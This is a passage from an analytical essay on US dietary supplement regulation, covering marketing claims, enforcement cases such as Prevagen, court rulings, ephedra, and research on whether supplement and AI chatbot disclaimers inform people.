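None of the 557 studies met all four criteria, but this is less damning than it sounds, because no single study can represent the totality of the evidence. The staff also did not judge whether any claim had adequate support, which would have required a full scientific review. The figures for each criterion are more informative. If only 2% of the studies tested the product on sale, buyers are mostly relying on research about something else.

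The 189 disease studies also suggest why the permitted wording can mislead. A company may have real evidence about people with diabetes and print a mild claim about healthy metabolism. That evidence doesn't show that the product helps healthy people, and a customer with diabetes may correctly guess that the research was about diabetes.

#### The industry's reply and what followed

Trade associations objected to the sample. In Nutraceuticals World's *Structure/Function Claims Fail to Meet Federal Requirements* (2012), John Shaw of the Natural Products Association said that 127 products out of an estimated 29,000 "shouldn't smear the entire industry". Steve Mister of the Council for Responsible Nutrition told New Hope Network that the sample was not random and concentrated on weight loss and immune function. Weight loss products in particular are known for exaggerated claims.

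These objections are right about the 20% figure. Nobody had a full list of supplements, so the Inspector General's staff could not draw a random sample. They said their findings applied only to the products they bought. An industry lawyer quoted in Nutritional Outlook's *Negative Dietary Supplement Report from the Department of Health and Human Services* suspected that most of the illegal claims came from obscure websites. That may be true, but the published results don't show how many came from shops, and the Inspector General did not name the companies.

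Mister also complained that the Inspector General had asked companies for their substantiation and then criticized them for leaving out unfavorable studies. "Why would I ever send them anything that was negative?" he asked. His criticism of the survey is fair, and it means that the 96% figure is little evidence of what companies had in their files. His question also illustrates the weakness of letting companies certify their own evidence.

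The Inspector General recommended that the FDA ask Congress for the power to review companies' evidence. *GAO Recommends that FDA Tighten its Grip on Structure/Function Claims* (Carvajal, 2011) reported that GAO had recommended a similar power for claims on food a year earlier. Each time, the FDA replied that it would consider the idea. In May 2017 the Inspector General's office closed its recommendation as unimplemented.

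The FDA agreed to improve its filing of notices and to watch the market more closely, and the Natural Products Association supported both steps. Companies can now send notices through an online portal, and the FDA posts them in public dockets, which should make them much easier to find.

### Letters about flu, Alzheimer's disease and COVID-19

The FDA often sends warning letters in batches, each about a single disease. In 2009 its main target was supplements sold for the H1N1 flu virus. Of 73 warning letters about supplements that year, 72 concerned claims on websites, according to NutraIngredients' *2009 review* (2010). Staff can find such claims with a search engine, and because the seller has named the disease, the agency seldom needs to argue about what the words imply.

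#### Alzheimer's disease

In 2016, GAO auditors spent two months looking at how companies marketed memory supplements and found 490 products, nearly all of them online. Most of the advertisements promised to boost, improve or maintain memory. The auditors also found 28 that appeared to link a supplement to Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease or dementia, and sent them to the FDA. FDA staff thought 27 made disease claims. By March 2017, the FDA had sent advisory letters to two firms, which complied. It said it would monitor the rest.

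In February 2019 the FDA announced letters to 17 companies, some sent jointly with the FTC, over products for Alzheimer's disease and other serious conditions. Three of the recipients, Gold Crown Natural Products, TEK Naturals and Pure Nootropics, had also advertised treatments for illnesses such as diabetes, epilepsy and cancer, according to Olshan's *FDA and FTC Focus On Dietary Supplement Industry Disease Claims*. The agencies threatened them with seizure and an injunction if they did not remove the claims.

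The FDA has occasionally carried out such threats. In 2011 it obtained an injunction against a Minnesota firm that kept advertising products for Alzheimer's disease after several warnings. In 2012 it had marshals seize supplements in New York that the seller marketed for dementia and other conditions. Of the FDA's 19 actions on memory supplements between 2006 and 2015, only these two were court actions.

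Large supplement companies generally want more enforcement. Mister urged the agencies to take action "going beyond issuing advisories" against what he called fringe marketers, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *GAO Reviews Dietary Supplement Claims as Aging Population Struggles With Memory Loss*. His members compete with those sellers and share their reputation, so they gain from strict enforcement of the rule against disease claims. They would gain less from a review of the evidence for structure/function claims, which they make themselves.

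#### COVID-19

The agencies moved faster at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 9, 2020, the FDA and the FTC announced joint warning letters to seven sellers of teas, essential oils, tinctures and colloidal silver, and gave them 48 hours to respond. One recipient, Herbal Amy, sold an herbal product named "Coronavirus Immune System". No treatment or vaccine was approved at the time, and a buyer who trusted these products might have taken fewer precautions or delayed seeking care.

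Later letters concerned more ordinary supplements. In February 2021 the FDA wrote to Mercola.com, a large online seller, about vitamin C, vitamin D3 and quercetin products that it had promoted for COVID-19. Other companies lawfully sold the same ingredients for immune support throughout the pandemic. The FDA could object when a seller named the virus, but customers in 2020 could easily connect immune support with COVID-19 even when the label didn't mention it.

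In December 2020, Congress also let the FTC seek civil penalties for a first deceptive claim about treating or preventing COVID-19. The FTC used this power in April 2021 against a Missouri chiropractor who sold vitamin D and zinc. The power expired with the public health emergency in May 2023. For most other supplement claims, a company that removes the offending words when it gets its first letter still pays nothing.

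### The Prevagen case

The FTC's longest recent supplement case concerned a company that had mostly stopped mentioning disease. Quincy Bioscience, in Wisconsin, sells Prevagen, a memory supplement based on a jellyfish protein. In October 2012 the FDA sent the company a warning letter, partly because some of its marketing referred to Alzheimer's disease. The date comes from the chronology in *Prevagen*, published by Truth in Advertising, a campaign group that complained to the FTC about the company and later filed briefs against it.

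In January 2017 the FTC and New York's attorney general sued Quincy over a different set of claims, that Prevagen improved memory and that this was "clinically shown". These were structure/function claims, so the company needed evidence for them but not approval. The two agencies alleged that Prevagen had done no better than a placebo on any measure of cognitive function in Quincy's own clinical trial. Quincy relied instead on results for subgroups.

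A district judge dismissed the case in September 2017, reasoning that the agencies had not shown that the company lacked substantiation. In February 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, revived it, holding that the FTC had plausibly alleged that the trial results contradicted the advertising.

The FTC then lost its best chance of getting customers' money back. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about payday loans, that the provision the FTC was using allowed injunctions but not refunds. That September, the district court dismissed the FTC's claim for money from Quincy.

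A jury finally heard New York's case in 2024. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Brain Claims Enjoined* reports that the jury found no competent and reliable scientific support for any of eight statements about memory and cognition. The jury also found that all eight had a tendency to deceive, but it considered only two materially misleading under New York law, both about reducing memory problems due to aging. A statement is material if it is likely to affect what people buy. It is hard to see why the jury did not consider the other six material, since someone shopping for a memory supplement would presumably care about an unsupported claim that it improves memory.

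In November 2024 the judge ordered Quincy, the maker of Prevagen, to stop using all eight statements and any similar ones. He confirmed on December 6 that the ban applied nationwide, because the statements all made similar unsupported claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prevagen Maker Must Stop Using Memory Aid Marketing Statements* (2024). He refused New York's request to add penalties and make Quincy give up profits. Quincy removed its memory-improvement claims but is still allowed to sell Prevagen.

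All three parties appealed, according to Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance* (2026). At the hearing on February 26, 2026, Quincy argued that the jury had in effect acquitted it over six of the statements, and that banning them punished it without liability. The judges questioned the word "acquitted", given that the jury had found that every statement lacked evidence. New York asked for another chance to seek money, and two of the three judges were concerned that the lower court had barely explained its refusal. The appeals court had not ruled when the law firm Mintz published this account in *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026) in March.

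The injunction came nearly eight years after the complaint and twelve years after the FDA's letter. Such a delay benefits a seller, who can keep advertising in the meantime. The claims did cost Quincy something, because it settled a private class action in 2020 over Truth in Advertising's objections. But the government plaintiffs had won no money from the company by the 2026 hearing.

The case was also unusually strong because the company had run a trial that the agencies could use against it. Few sellers in the Inspector General's study could have been caught this way, since hardly any of the research they submitted tested their own products. A company that never runs a trial still lacks good evidence, but the FTC has no failed result to quote. If regulators mainly pursue claims that a company's own data contradict, they give sellers a reason not to collect data.

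### Lawful claims that suggest a disease benefit

The Prevagen jury could decide whether a claim had evidence behind it. It is much harder to act against a structure/function claim that has some support, or is too vague to test, when buyers take it as a promise about disease. The FDA accepted that buyers might read claims this way when it wrote the 2000 rule, and later studies suggest that this is common.

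The HHS Office of Inspector General had looked at how people understand supplement labels nine years before its study of claims. *Dietary Supplement Labels* (2003) drew on 100 labels from shops around Boston and industry conferences, interviews with 76 people with an interest in the subject, and seven focus groups. Neither the consumers nor the health professionals in the focus groups could tell the types of claims apart. Focus groups are too small to measure how common this confusion is, but the failure of doctors and other professionals to recognize the difference is a bad sign for a system based on it.

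Manufacturers also complained to the staff that the wording restrictions made it difficult to express a product's benefits clearly. A company with decent evidence that its product helps with an illness has to describe the benefit indirectly, so its label looks much like that of a competitor with no such evidence.

#### Fish oil

Heart health is a good example because it has a large market and plenty of research. In *Health Claims and Doses of Fish Oil Supplements in the US*, published in JAMA Cardiology in 2023, Assadourian and colleagues examined the labels of 2,819 fish oil supplements in a national database. Of these, 2,082 (about 74%) made at least one health-related claim. Only 399 of those used a claim the FDA had reviewed. The other 1,683 (81%) made only structure/function claims, such as "supports heart health", and claims about the heart were the most common kind.

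Large randomized trials have generally not found that over-the-counter fish oil prevents heart attacks or strokes in the general population. In a study of 255 products from 16 leading makers and retailers, only 24 supplied a daily dose of at least 2 grams of the two main omega-3 fatty acids, EPA and DHA, and the median was 0.6 grams. A shopper who had read about trials of high-dose prescription products would usually be buying something much weaker.

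The label study shows that fish oil companies rarely choose the reviewed claim when an unreviewed one is available. The researchers did not ask shoppers what they thought "supports heart health" meant. Separate experiments have tested how people read such claims and the disclaimers beside them.

The reviewed wording helps explain that choice. It is a qualified health claim, which the FDA allows on weaker evidence than an ordinary health claim if the seller describes the limits of that evidence. For omega-3, the approved sentence begins "Supportive but not conclusive research shows". "Supports heart health" is shorter and leaves out both the uncertainty and the disease, though a buyer can easily infer the disease.

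Food companies have made the same choice. GAO reported in 2011 that FDA staff had surveyed grocery labels from 2006 and 2007 and found qualified health claims on 0.4% of them and structure/function claims on 5.5%. GAO also cited a university study of foods eligible for a qualified health claim, which found that fewer than 5% of packages carried the claim and that companies promoted the foods' benefits with other kinds of claim instead.

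Companies that use claims the FDA has reviewed can still get into trouble over the details. In February 2010 the FDA sent Diamond Food a warning letter about its bagged walnuts. The company had printed most of the approved sentence about walnuts and heart disease, but added a line about omega-3 and put heart symbols beside the omega-3 content. The FDA objected that the evidence did not show omega-3 was the beneficial substance in walnuts. Its reading of the science was careful and probably correct. The FDA usually does not give "supports heart health" on a bottle of fish oil the same scrutiny.

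## Whether disclaimers tell people what they need to know

A fish oil label with the claim "supports heart health" must also include a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to treat disease. AI companies now use similar disclaimers, such as "AI can make mistakes", and their models' answers sometimes include a note that the model is not a doctor.

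A disclaimer can inform the buyer, determine the product's legal category, or protect the seller from liability. It can do the last two even if nobody reads it, so it matters which purpose people have in mind when they defend disclaimers.

### Legal category and liability

A disclaimer's effect on a product's legal category is the easiest to establish because legislators create it. A supplement seller who leaves out the disclaimer loses protection for its structure/function claims, whether or not any customer would have noticed it. Under a comparable Texas rule, legal software is not practicing law if it clearly states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer.

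Liability is less certain. Jamie Lanphear, of the law firm Reed Smith, examined how US courts might treat AI tools that give health advice. Companies usually state in their terms of use that people should not rely on the output in place of professional advice, and she expects these terms to be central to any company's defense. But a line such as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", which OpenAI uses for ChatGPT Health, is also a warning, and an injured user can argue that the warning was inadequate. If a company designs a product to read medical records and suggest whether to seek care, it invites the reliance it warns against. The company's defense is weaker still if the chatbot contradicts the terms when a user asks whether it is giving medical advice.

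Lanphear was writing for defense lawyers and predicting arguments that courts have mostly not yet ruled on. She thought causation might be a stronger defense than the disclaimer, since a company can point to the user's existing illness or failure to see a doctor. In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive bars companies from excluding product liability by contract.

### Experiments on supplement labels

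In a 2015 review in Health Affairs, Aaron Kesselheim and two colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital found 11 studies of supplement disclaimers, some experiments and some surveys. According to Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, consumers either did not notice the disclaimer or said it did not change their view of the product. When researchers randomly showed people a product with or without the disclaimer, the two groups' opinions differed little. Many people still believed that the FDA had evaluated a product after reading that it had not.

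The largest survey in the review covered 3,500 adults. Among supplement users, 48.8% agreed that a government agency must approve herbal products and weight-loss supplements for effectiveness before sale, as did 45% of non-users. That belief is false, and the disclaimer's first sentence is supposed to tell people so.

Some consumers dismissed the disclaimer as "a mandatory statement of liability protection", according to the trade publication MM+M. They were wrong about its legal purpose, but the mistake is understandable because the disclaimer's second sentence describes what the seller intends, not whether the product works. A statement that the FDA had approved a product did make people think it safer, but they don't seem to treat a lack of approval as a warning.

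The prescribed wording may be part of the problem. People who learned how DSHEA regulates supplements rated them as less safe and less effective than a control group did. But researchers taught them this in a lesson too long for a label, which has room for two sentences.

Warnings can also backfire. *Common use of dietary supplements for bipolar disorder* cites research by Mason and colleagues suggesting that labels meant to make supplements seem less safe may lead some consumers to think them more effective. Perhaps people assume that a product that needs a warning is strong enough to work. The same article cites a survey in which only a quarter of users would stop taking a supplement if regulators said it was ineffective. The rest might keep buying a supplement even if they fully understood its disclaimer.

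These results are consistent with *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012), which reviewed 18 experiments and concluded that mandatory disclaimers caused confusion in all of them and were ineffective or harmful in 15. Stronger wording has sometimes worked better. The Tan Sheet's *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study* describes an FTC study which found that "strong" disclaimers could significantly change how much scientific proof people thought a health claim had. But the same publication's *Disclosure Statements In Testimonial Ads Largely Ineffective* reports that two other FTC-funded studies, on supplement advertisements with customer testimonials, found disclosures largely ineffective. Positive testimonials are probably harder to counteract than statements about research.

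#### What people infer from "heart health"

Newer experiments measure the impression a disclaimer would have to correct. *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (Assadourian, Peterson and Navar, 2025) reports two randomized online surveys with 4,403 US adults in total. In one, 2,239 people each saw one of four labels for the same fish oil. Among those who saw "supports heart health", 62.5% thought the product was likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with 53.9% of those who saw a label with no health claim. The difference was larger among people who did not take fish oil (56.0% against 43.3%).

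A third group saw the qualified health claim that the FDA allows. The front of the label read that fish oil "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease", and the required wording about the limits of the evidence was in smaller type on the back. Of this group, 60.3% expected protection against heart attacks. So a claim that named the disease and came with an explanation of the evidence left people with about the same belief as a claim that did neither. The researchers did not test the same front label without the explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanation helped.

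Existing beliefs about fish oil complicate these figures, and for the other survey the researchers invented a supplement called Viadin H. About 40% of people who saw a heart claim thought it would lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with 20% to 23% of those who saw a claim about the brain or cognition. Some people also expected Viadin H to prevent cancer or osteoporosis, which no label mentioned, so part of the sample was probably guessing. But guessing would not explain why the answers varied with the label.

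Both surveys confirm what the FDA conceded in 2000, that some permitted phrases suggest disease prevention to buyers, though neither survey varied the DSHEA disclaimer or measured purchases. The older experiments found that the disclaimer changed few minds, so it is unlikely to remove an impression this common.

### Disclaimers in the answers of AI models

AI developers have no prescribed disclaimer like the one in DSHEA, and many of their models have stopped volunteering disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They used 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. They also gave the models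 that could read images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin photographs, with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They submitted each question and image three times.

Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of the 2022 model's answers to medical questions, but in only 12.4% of answers from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. For answers about images, the reported share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 included no disclaimers in either kind of answer.

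Disclaimers clearly became less common in these models, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2025 average for images is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results, because one of that year's four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers for 26% of skin photographs and 69% of chest X-rays. The early disclaimers were also poorly placed. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of its medication safety answers, where a mistake about a drug interaction could be dangerous.

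The definition of a disclaimer matters even more, because Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the model was not a medical professional but deliberately excluded advice to consult a doctor. They also accessed the models through programming interfaces, so they would have missed any standing notice on a chatbot's web page.

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, did count advice to see a doctor. They gave 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should see a medical professional. Grok 3, which had produced no disclaimers in the earlier study, told patients to see a professional in 89% of its answers, whether or not their symptoms got worse. All four models gave more urgent advice in more urgent cases, but most also usually sent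 patients to a doctor when the human raters thought online advice was enough at first. Patients who are told to see a doctor about everything may learn to ignore the advice.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, found the same division in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. An AI judge classified 85% of the answers as recommending a professional and 11% as including a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The first figure may be somewhat high, because in a test sample human coders found such a recommendation in 74% of answers, while the judge found one in 85%.

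Flathers and colleagues found no clear trend in disclaimers across generations of models. Twenty-one models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. xAI's Grok 4.3, a successor to Grok 3, included one in more than half of its answers to patients and caregivers. The 2025 study used different questions, but the decline it found was evidently neither universal nor permanent.

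How often a single model adds disclaimers also varies with the task. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o had almost stopped adding them to answers about medical images by late 2024. But *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of children's hip X-rays, found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested questions about low back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers that involved images.

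A disclaimer would be most useful if it appeared when the answer was most likely to be wrong. Sharma and colleagues found some sign of this, since the models that read images less accurately included more disclaimers. But that compares different models, and a user normally has one answer from one model. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compared answers within a model, using ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often a case drew a disclaimer and how often it drew a potentially harmful answer, so the disclaimer would have been a poor warning of harm.

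Sharma and colleagues want developers to require disclaimers in all medical answers. Their study measured only how often disclaimers appear, so it cannot show that requiring them would make users safer. Losing "I am not a doctor" may matter little, because most people who ask a chatbot a question already know it isn't a doctor. Advice to see a doctor today is more useful, and models still often give it.

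### Whether warnings change reliance on AI

The most direct test of a short disclaimer had a mildly encouraging result. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people online and paid them a bonus for correct answers. They each answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers chose the advice so that much of it was wrong.

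About a quarter of participants saw advice that ended with a reminder beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The table compares them with participants who saw the advice alone, in cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI. A jar estimate counts as following the advice if the person moved more than halfway toward it.

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
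|---|---|---|
| LSAT: followed advice that was right | 66% | 71% |
| LSAT: rejected advice that was wrong | 44% | 56% |
| Jars: followed advice that would have helped | 80% | 74% |
| Jars: rejected advice that would not have helped | 39% | 47% |

On the LSAT questions, the reminder helped people tell good advice from bad. The ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant increase. Two more elaborate interventions, highlighting uncertain words and withholding the final answer, did not significantly improve this ratio. On the jar task, the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio and seems to have made people more cautious about all advice. The reminder did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

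Even with the reminder, people accepted 44% of the wrong LSAT advice they had first disagreed with. They were in a better position than most users, because they had to work out their own answer before seeing the AI's and could earn money for being right. Someone with a new symptom often has no answer of her own to compare with the AI's. Bo and colleagues also warned that people may stop noticing a fixed message after seeing it many times.

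Longer warnings can change attitudes toward AI health advice. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups, who all viewed the same five scripted health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The others first read cards that each described a risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with it. Some sets of cards were specific to health, and some explained how language models work.

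People who read the cards trusted AI less for health information than people who saw the generic line, with average ratings of 2.73 and 3.13 on a five-point scale. Health-specific cards lowered trust further, while explaining how the models work had no clear effect. The cards also reduced people's preference for AI over a web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence was 3.85 among those who read them and 3.97 among those who did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Many participants wrote that they would be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. The cards did make people who already understood AI well more confident, but this group needed the help least.

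People can also trust an AI less without judging its answers any better, and a person who distrusts a correct answer may be worse off. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether participants could spot a bad answer. Because every group in the experiment saw a disclaimer, it also cannot show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect.

### The case for disclaimers

Disclaimers still have a reasonable defense. They are cheap and usually true, and they leave the decision with the buyer. The alternative is often to ban or delay a claim, which can keep good information from people, as it did with folic acid. A weak disclaimer might therefore look acceptable if it helps a few readers.

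The experiments partly support this. The reminder in Bo and colleagues' study was one sentence long and helped somewhat on one task. But the warnings that lowered trust in AI health advice would be much harder for a company to adopt. Zhou and colleagues made people wait five seconds on each card and rate its importance, and few companies would require that of their customers before every conversation.

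A disclaimer can be accurate without telling people what they need to know, so accuracy counts less in its favor than it might seem. The FDA has not evaluated the claim "supports heart health", but a buyer who reads this on the label still doesn't know whether the capsule prevents heart attacks. Similarly, telling patients that a chatbot is not a doctor doesn't help them judge whether a particular answer is safe to follow.

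Respect for choice is the best of the three arguments, but it depends on the buyer understanding the choice. Nearly half of the adults in the largest survey thought the government had already checked that supplements work. A disclaimer that leaves that belief in place does little for their freedom to decide, and it can do harm if officials allow a misleading claim because it carries a disclaimer. Kesselheim and colleagues had this worry about prescription drugs after a 2012 court decision suggested that companies might be allowed to promote unapproved uses if they added a disclaimer like the one on supplements. They thought such a disclaimer would not inform patients adequately.

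On this evidence, disclaimers are useful mainly for setting a product's legal category, which they do because the law gives them that effect. They also give sellers some protection from liability, though how much is uncertain for AI. Short standard disclaimers have a poor record of informing people, and specific instructions about what to check seem more promising.

Regulators could find out whether a disclaimer informs buyers by testing its wording on them before relying on it. In its research on qualified health claims, the FDA sensibly set the standard that people should rate the evidence for a claim as weaker when the claim carries a disclaimer. The supplement disclaimer would probably fail a similar test, but only Congress could change its wording.

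## The case for and against categories set by marketing

Since disclaimers inform so few buyers, the supplement rules need some other justification for letting a seller's words decide which law applies. Defenders can build a reasonable one from four premises:

- Sellers control what they say about a product, so they can choose a category and stay within it.
- Buyers act on what sellers say, so a claim is a good guide to how people will use the product.
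- Claims are public, so officials can check them without a laboratory or a clinical trial.
- Free speech law makes it hard to ban a doubtful claim that a disclaimer might correct, but officials may still use a claim as evidence of what a product is for.

If all this is true, claims are an inexpensive and fair way to decide which products need the same scrutiny as drugs. The argument also depends on the assumption that products sold with modest claims are rarely dangerous in themselves. Ephedra, a herbal stimulant that the FDA banned from supplements in 2004, is the best test of that assumption.

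### Sellers, buyers and officials

A company controls its own label, so it can predict fairly well whether its product will be classified as a supplement or a drug. It can read the FDA's examples and delete a phrase that would probably make the product a drug. A rule based on customers' behavior would be harder to follow, because the maker of a mood supplement cannot stop people with depression from buying it.

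But a seller can also profit from what other people say about its product. In 2023, TikTok users promoted the plant compound berberine as "nature's Ozempic", after the diabetes drug that many people take to lose weight. A company selling berberine for "healthy metabolism" could gain customers from the comparison without repeating it. If the company posted the videos on its own website, the FDA could use them as evidence, much as it used Enlifta's customer testimonials, but if the company said nothing, the agency would have little to quote. DSHEA even lets shops display a balanced article about a supplement, away from the bottles, if it doesn't promote a particular brand.

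Claims influence buyers, but the effect depends on what people already believe. Most people in the fish oil experiment expected protection from heart attacks even when the label made no health claim. The wording made a bigger difference for Viadin H, an invented supplement. Restrictions on wording therefore probably matter most for unfamiliar products.

Officials can easily spot the name of a disease in a claim, but deciding whether a permitted claim is true takes far more work, as the Prevagen case showed. The FDA also has no complete list of supplements to check.

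### *Pearson v. Shalala*: disclosure before bans

The free speech premise rests largely on *Pearson v. Shalala*, a 1999 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, who marketed supplements, had asked the FDA to authorize four health claims. Three said that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of certain cancers, fiber the risk of colorectal cancer, and omega-3 fatty acids the risk of coronary heart disease. The fourth said that 0.8 mg of folic acid in a supplement was more effective against neural tube defects, a type of birth defect, than a lower amount in ordinary food.

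The FDA rejected all four claims because they lacked significant scientific agreement. It also refused to allow them with a disclaimer, arguing that consumers might not be able to tell which claims were preliminary.

The judges applied the Supreme Court's test for commercial speech, from the 1980 case *Central Hudson*. The government may ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns unlawful activity. It may restrict other commercial speech only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and goes no further than necessary.

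Government lawyers argued that any health claim without significant scientific agreement was inherently misleading. This argument depended on the premise that shoppers could exercise no judgment of their own once they had read a claim. The court called the argument "almost frivolous", a phrase the winning plaintiffs quoted in a supplement magazine (Pearson and Shaw, in *First Amendment Suit Against The FDA*).

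The lawyers also argued that the FDA could ban even a claim that was only potentially misleading, without first trying a disclaimer. The judges agreed that protecting health and preventing fraud were substantial interests, but they did not think a ban was a reasonable fit if a disclaimer could serve them. They suggested wording such as "The FDA does not approve this claim". The FDA's *Food Labeling* (1999) later described the holding as barring the agency from rejecting a potentially misleading health claim unless it also reasonably determined that no disclaimer would eliminate the deception.

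Admirers of *Pearson* sometimes overlook its limits. The court left room for a ban when the evidence against a claim outweighs the evidence for it, or when the support is much weaker, such as one or two old studies. It also treated the products as safe. When the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 1999, Judge Laurence Silberman noted that the government had never contended that these supplements threatened anyone's health. The decision therefore offers little help to sellers of dangerous supplements.

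Lower courts went further. *Health Claims Regulation* (Losh, 2013) traces how the FDA rejected the four claims again after the appeal and kept losing in court. In 2002, a district judge found that about a third of some 150 studies supported the antioxidant claim. The FDA had discounted many of those studies for errors or weak designs, but the judge held that the agency could not suppress the claim without empirical evidence that a disclaimer would fail. The FDA then began evaluating qualified health claims, like the one for omega-3, as a separate group.

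Losh thought judges were harming consumers by replacing the FDA's scientific judgment with their own. She was right about the antioxidant case, because the number of favorable studies means little if many of them are poor. The judges' demand for evidence about disclaimers was fairer. The FDA had predicted how consumers would react without testing it, and a government that wants to suppress speech should have to test such predictions.

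The *Pearson* court had not tested disclaimers either, but it treated them as an adequate remedy. Later experiments mostly suggest that short disclaimers change few minds. An agency defending a ban today would have a stronger record than the FDA had in 1999, though it would still need test results for the particular claim and disclaimer wording. *Pearson* supports disclosure as a matter of law, but the practical case for it depends on whether people understand what the seller discloses.

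### *Whitaker v. Thompson*: claims as evidence

*Pearson* left it unclear why, if the First Amendment protects doubtful health claims, the FDA may treat a lawful supplement as an illegal drug because of a sentence on its label. The D.C. Circuit answered that question in *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004).

Julian Whitaker and others wanted to sell saw palmetto extract with a label saying that 320 mg a day may improve urine flow and relieve other urinary symptoms of mild benign prostatic hyperplasia, a noncancerous enlargement of the prostate. The FDA said that a health claim could be about preventing a disease but not treating one, so the label would make the extract a drug.

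The judges admitted that the sentence fitted the statutory definitions of both a health claim and a drug claim. They accepted the FDA's distinction as reasonable, partly because every example Congress discussed in 1990 concerned prevention. The FDA had also argued that men who relieved their symptoms with a supplement might put off seeing a doctor, who could have found prostate cancer. "None of these is a knock-down argument," the court wrote, but it deferred to the agency because the statute was ambiguous. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, but left earlier rulings that relied on it in place.

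The constitutional part of *Whitaker* does not depend on deference. The district court had reasoned that the label promoted an unlawful sale and so had no protection, but the sale was unlawful only because of the label. The appeals court agreed that this looked circular and rebuilt the argument:

1. The government may require testing and approval before a company sells a drug, which Whitaker did not dispute.
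2. Whether a substance is a drug depends on its intended use.
3. A seller's claims are evidence of that intended use.
4. The First Amendment allows the government to use speech as evidence of intent, as when a defendant's words show that he chose his victim because of race.

The FDA could read the label to determine what Whitaker meant to sell. On this reasoning, the law regulates the sale, and the label is only evidence of what kind of sale it is.

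The comparison with a violent crime isn't perfect. Hitting someone is illegal whatever the attacker says, whereas selling saw palmetto is legal until the seller claims that it treats an enlarged prostate. The seller's words therefore matter much more in Whitaker's case, and calling them evidence may hide that. Still, barring officials from using claims to establish intended use looks worse, because a company could then promise that an untested extract cures cancer and argue that it was merely selling a food. The Supreme Court declined to hear Whitaker's appeal, according to a later note alongside The Tan Sheet's *Saw Palmetto Claims Appeal Shot Down; Emord Eyes Supreme Court* (2004).

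### Ephedra and physical danger

Jonathan Emord, the lawyer who argued both cases for the supplement sellers, also represented a company that challenged the ephedra ban, a dispute about the product itself rather than the claims made for it.

Ephedra, or ma huang, contains ephedrine and related stimulants that raise blood pressure and heart rate. Companies sold it mainly for weight loss, energy and athletic performance, and DSHEA let them do so without approval. *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra* (Crosse, 2003), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, cites an industry estimate that Americans consumed as many as 3 billion servings a year.

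From January 1993 to October 2000, the FDA received 1,398 reports of harm linked to these products, including 81 deaths, 69 strokes and 32 heart attacks (Consumer Reports' *Testimony On Dietary Supplements Before The Senate Commerce Committee*). By July 2003 it had received 2,277 reports, 15 times as many as for St John's wort, the next most reported herb.

Metabolife International had far more information than the FDA. The company had records of 14,684 calls that mentioned at least one health problem in someone taking its ephedra product, Metabolife 356. GAO found 92 heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths in these records, and in more than a third of these serious cases the customer gave an age under 30. Where the records included the dose or length of use, most of the serious cases were in people who had followed the label. Crosse testified that manufacturers did not have to send such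 reports to the FDA at the time, or tell it which products they made.

None of these reports alone proves that ephedra caused the harm, and some heart attacks would be expected among so many users even without it. But strokes and heart attacks are uncommon in young adults, and they are the kind of harm one would expect from a drug that raises blood pressure. A study commissioned by the FDA estimated that the agency received reports of fewer than 1% of the harmful events associated with supplements.

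In 1997, the FDA first proposed limits on dietary supplements containing ephedrine alkaloids. The dates below come mainly from the FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) and the litigation that followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
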